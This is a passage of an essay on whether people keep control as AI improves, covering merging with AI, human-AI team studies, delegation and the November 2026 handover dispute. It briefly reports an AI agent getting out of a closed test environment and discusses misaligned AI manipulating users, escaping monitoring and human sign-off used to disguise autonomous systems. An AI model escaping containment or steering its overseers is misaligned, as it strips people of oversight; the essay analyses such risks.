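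This is close to the economists' model. A mathematician worked on a famous problem because she wanted to solve it, and the methods she invented along the way were a by-product that everyone else could use. When AI supplies the solution, she has less reason to try. Unlike in Maria's case, AI's proofs may also contain new methods, but somebody still has to extract them.

Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, gives an example that supports the signatories. At about 11 he failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem but discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers, and he later understood that topic much better because he had found the pattern himself. He didn't sign because he thinks mathematicians range from those who seek understanding to solve problems to those who solve problems to gain understanding, and he didn't want to tell either group that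 its temperament was wrong.

In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians have always relied on theorems they haven't fully digested, and that computer-checked proofs give them more to build on. He compares difficult problem-solving to finding longitude at sea, once a prized skill that satellites made unnecessary. The comparison works for people who only need the answer. It works less well for further discovery, because mathematicians often start new work from an existing proof, while a navigator's job ends once the position is known. It would work better if AI also took over that new work, which is no longer far-fetched.

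In *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, the economist Cowen (2026) expects something similar in economics, where fewer people may carry the field's basic ways of thinking in their heads once a machine supplies the right answer. He finds this disturbing but expects enormous benefits for the science.

M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich whose reply appears beside Nguyen's, agrees that understanding matters more than results, but blames universities as well as companies. Universities have long judged young mathematicians by their publication lists, so they have little reason to complain when a machine produces publications efficiently. They could change this by giving as much credit for a clear explanation of a machine's proof as for a new theorem. Explanation would then be paid work instead of a by-product, and in the economists' model it would be a contribution that, like AI's own discoveries,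 doesn't shrink when AI's advice gets better.

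## Whether merging with AI would keep people in control

Even if universities learn to reward people who explain machines' proofs, those people may have little say over what the machines do next. Altman's protective argument, that people should merge with superhuman AI so as not to lose out to it, addresses that worry. It has four premises:

1. Somebody will build AI that is more capable than people.
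2. People who stay separate from that AI will lose their influence over the future.
3. People who join with it will keep their influence.
4. Engineers can make the join possible in time.

Even a perfect link between a brain and an AI would not keep people in control if it came too late, or if the person no longer influenced what the combined system did.

### Whether people need the protection

In 2017 Altman wrote that the process "probably cannot be stopped", but on 30 November 2026 he argued for limiting it. OpenAI's post *People must remain in control of the future*, which he wrote with the company's president, Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the two would rather never build it than lose control of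 it. OpenAI also says it paused work on its strongest models in September because an agent had got out of a closed test environment, so a leading company can stop for a while. But the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a lab that ignored it. It is still sensible to plan for somebody building superhuman AI.

The limits on AI in this proposal would loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. This gives brain links a new purpose, since more capable people could live with more capable AI. But regulators would have to test people with their assistants switched off. Otherwise, each better assistant would raise the human score and loosen the limit on the next assistant.

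Altman expected people to lose influence because he thought two species can't both be dominant. That assumes the AI wants to dominate. People could also lose influence without conflict, by handing over one decision after another because the machine decides better each time. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI lab who doesn't want a benevolent AI to rule people but sees no other outcome once superintelligence exists.

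Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the expectation that AI will sideline humans the "silent consensus". He argued against it in a Harvard lecture in October 2026, published as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), and stressed that the views were his own. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people accept the idea because they think it inevitable, whether or not they think it good. He also argued that if its supporters had known five or ten years ago what today's AI can do, they would have predicted far more unemployment than there is.

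He is right about jobs, but employment is a poor measure of influence, because someone can keep her job while her decisions matter less and less. If people lose influence by delegating, merging with AI is an odd remedy, since it makes delegating easier. Merging would help only if the human part kept contributing something.

### What a person adds to a better machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that had tested a person alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. A difference of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

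The team beat both the person and the AI by 0.46 when the person was the better of the two, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. One group of researchers got both results by running the same experiment on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people with the AI's advice 69 per cent. In identifying birds, the AI was also right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone managed 81 per cent and the team 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people know when to overrule the AI only if they are good at the task.

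Most of those experiments used programs that sort things into categories, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* points out, so their results might reveal little about chatbots. In October 2026 the same three researchers published an update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the first.

| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
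|---|---|---|
| AI in the experiments | Mostly older classifiers | Generative AI only |
| Team compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with the better partner | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Results behind the last comparison | 370 | 171 |

The pattern is the same, and the margins of error overlap, so the larger loss in the last column doesn't show that teams are getting worse. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The update covers only peer-reviewed experiments, which tend to lag behind the newest models. The comparison is also slightly harsh on teams, because when the partners are about equally good, luck helps decide which one scores higher, and the team is measured against that higher score.

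Other recent work is more encouraging. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people alone answered 55.5 per cent of questions correctly and GPT-4o alone 71 per cent, while people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. They also did better than they had alone on questions the AI couldn't solve, which they couldn't have done just by copying its answers. The gap between person and machine was about the same in the hotel review study, where working together hurt performance. The results may differ because the hotel reviewers received a verdict to accept or reject, whereas explanation and clarification seem to have helped the people working with GPT-4o. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though they warn that this doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement.

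GPT-4o is an old model, however, and a person has less to add as the gap between person and model widens. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a contest in which human experts and language models predicted how well new ventures would do before anyone knew the results. Combining the best expert's predictions with those of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave no improvement over the model alone. Only adding another model's predictions helped, and the gain was slight. The experts and models made their predictions separately, so the result doesn't rule out gains from working together.

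### How an extender turns into a replacement

Suppose Maria's assistant recommends what to do about each of 100 repairs a year (an invented number). She sees the recommendation and the reasons, and taps "approve" or "change". The assistant improves, but the screen stays the same.

| | Right before she looks | Recommendations she changes | Errors she fixes | Right answers she spoils | Right in the end |
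|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 80 | 16 | 11 | 3 | 88 |
| Year 3 | 95 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 94 |
| Year 5 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99 |

(Her other changes replace one wrong answer with another.)

In the first year this is A[E], a person whom the assistant extends, and together they do better than the assistant alone. By the third year her checking does slightly more harm than good, as the accuracy formula predicts for casual checking of a good system, so the owners have a reason to tell her to stop interfering. By the fifth, the repairs would be the same without her. She still taps the button and would probably say that she makes the decisions, but the arrangement has become A ← E.

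Hernández-Orallo and Vold warned in 2019 that companies' pursuit of profit and users' reluctance to think hard could make extenders' abilities grow faster than their users', so that users lose control of the partnership. A brain implant would not prevent this, because it would deliver recommendations and collect approvals faster without making Maria better at spotting the one wrong recommendation in a hundred.

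Competition weakens her position further. A rival firm could run the same assistant with nobody tapping the button, saving a salary and the time spent waiting for a person. Altman's "one team" therefore protects people only if nobody is free to use a team made up only of machines. Ball admits he could be wrong if AI companies that run themselves begin to outcompete human ones.

### Whether the link would be ready in time

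In November 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, judged that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, and also might not (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*). Teslo reports that many people in San Francisco expect AI that improves itself within months. These people are close to the industry and may be too excited, but brain interfaces are so far behind that even a large error in their forecasts might not matter. Neuralink has only just opened its first late-stage trial, Subsense doesn't aim to sell a consumer device before 2031, and Martins and colleagues expected their full brain/cloud link between 2039 and 2049. If superhuman AI researchers came three years later than Mowshowitz thinks possible, they would still arrive before Subsense's target date, and a device that reads and stimulates some neurons is a long way from a shared mind.

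Some obstacles to merging with AI are also hard to remove with money. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024), the philosopher Susan Schneider notes that regulators approve implants slowly and that healthy people may refuse the surgery, so chips may never spread beyond medical use. She adds that a chip in the wrong part of the brain might reduce the user's consciousness if silicon can't support it.

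Superhuman AI might speed up merging by designing better implants, but people would then be relying on an AI they hadn't yet merged with to design their protection against it.

Advocates can avoid the timing problem by counting looser kinds of connection as a merge. Altman allowed that a close friendship with a chatbot could count. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, which Ball wrote in early 2024, before he joined OpenAI, suggests that earphones, headsets or just a better user interface might be enough. On this definition the merge is already under way, and the experiments on human-AI teams are fairly direct evidence of how well it protects people.

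### Steering by goals, and merging slowly

Ball's essay also contains a good reply to that evidence. He imagines each person as the head of a vast organisation of AI workers, limited by the number and quality of their goals rather than by their technical skills. By this standard, it doesn't matter that Maria never overrules the assistant in the fifth year. If she started wanting the most durable repairs instead of the cheapest, the assistant would recommend different work, so she would still be in control. The owners of the flats already have this kind of control over Maria, who works for them even though they couldn't compare three roof quotes themselves.

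The owners keep control because they can see whether the roof leaks, and can dismiss Maria or take her to court. Someone who steers an AI by goals alone needs similar powers, including the ability to judge its results and to stop it, and the goals must be her own. Ball speculates that an AI with access to brain data might express a user's desires better than she could, and that brain-stimulating devices might show her connections between her ideas that she had missed. A system that did both would be helping to write its own instructions. AI has already out-argued elite debaters using only text. So steering by goals works better for someone who stays separate from the AI than for someone who has merged with it.

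Altman expected the merge to be gradual. A gradual merge has advantages over armies and companies switching to machines all at once, because people would have time to write laws, and problems would show up in thousands of users before they reached billions. But Altman also remarked that gradual processes are hard to notice. Schneider compares people's growing reliance on chatbots to a frog in slowly heating water. In Maria's case, the handover didn't happen in any single year. Going slowly helps if somebody tracks how often people still change the outcome, and if people who dislike what they see can leave. Ball hoped that people could opt out, but doubted that market forces alone would let them.

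### A link that runs both ways

A channel that lets a user direct an AI also lets the AI, or the company that runs it, influence the user. This matters most if the AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its users don't share. Hernández-Orallo and Vold worry about extenders that study a person to find the interventions that best improve some score. This could lead to surveillance and manipulation far beyond what phones allow.

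Someone who stays separate from a misaligned system can stop using it, ask other people what they think, and help to shut it down. Someone who has merged with it can do these things only by becoming the person she is without it, and the system may have influenced her thinking before she decides whether to disconnect. OpenAI's proposal would base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do. Someone who did part of her thinking with a model could not monitor it independently.

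Schneider thinks people could be absorbed into something larger than any one assistant. In her Global Brain Argument, AI first becomes "hyperintelligent", a term she applies even to today's chatbots because they far exceed people in some ways while failing in others. At least one such AI then grows into a "global brain", a worldwide network that takes in search engines and popular apps and adapts as a whole, much as an economy does. People become nodes in this network, and so part of the global brain, by exchanging information with it through phones, wearables or implants.

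She believes the AI is already intelligent enough and many people are already nodes, since social media feeds both learn from their users and shape them. It is harder to tell whether a global brain already exists, because such a network could have hidden abilities, but in January 2025 she thought one would probably exist within five to ten years.

Being part of a larger system doesn't by itself take away people's control. Shoppers affect the economy and are affected by it, and most still make up their own minds. Schneider is concerned because parts often lose freedom when a whole forms. A cell in a body can do less than a cell living alone, although the body can do far more. This is a problem for Altman's idea of "one team", because a body's cells are about as united as a team can be, yet the body constantly replaces them.

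She also describes a problem that no single company could solve. Each developer tries to make its own products safe, but competing companies' products also interact, and together they may form a "megasystem" whose behaviour nobody designed and nobody has the authority to correct. Users might not be able to find out how far the network they had joined extended. She doesn't claim that such a network would be conscious, or that it would necessarily be bad, since it might warn people of pandemics and natural disasters. Her argument applies to phones as well as implants, so people could not avoid joining such a network just by refusing surgery.

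### Humans as a way round the rules

Many proposed safeguards require a human to make the final decision, but Hernández-Orallo and Vold pointed out that this could backfire. If the law bans an autonomous system but allows a person who uses an extender, a company has a reason to hire the person and let the system do the work. They call such people extended "zombies" and give a ban on autonomous weapons as an example. Under such a ban, a machine could still choose every target as long as a soldier approved each one.

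Software licences usually make the user responsible for acting on an AI's recommendation, so a person who approves a wrong one is blamed for a decision she didn't really make. Merging with AI would make such cases harder to detect. An inspector who watches a worker approve a hundred repairs in four minutes can conclude that she isn't checking them, but he couldn't observe approvals that took place inside her head.

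Rules could require a test of what the person contributes, not just her presence. An inspector might slip known errors into the recommendations and count how many she catches. In the fifth year Maria would probably fail, and the rule would then have to treat the system as autonomous.

### The dispute of November 2026

How much people should hand over to AI became a public dispute on 25 November 2026, when Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). Citing people familiar with internal discussions, Mills wrote that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once these are safe. She also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over"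 to AI. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Anthropic's rivals spoke up for human control without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Musk has long predicted that superintelligence will make people "like pet Labradors", but he backs brain implants to preserve some human advantage.

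Amodei rejected the Axios account the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but held a "mixed" view of letting AI complete whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). Axios stood by its report, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans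 to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) points out that Amodei didn't address his earlier remarks.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Altman has also called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", and both companies sell systems that complete increasingly long tasks on their own. Mowshowitz opposes a handover too, but he argues in *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that strong forces would push towards one even if the AI were aligned, and that saying "handover is not the plan" isn't a plan.

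Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is useful for a car, because somebody chose its destination. It is harder to apply to a government, because much of governing consists of tasks, such as ranking housing applications, drafting regulations and deciding which roads to repair. Elected officials could keep all their formal powers and still approve the AI's recommendation each time, as Maria does in the fifth year.
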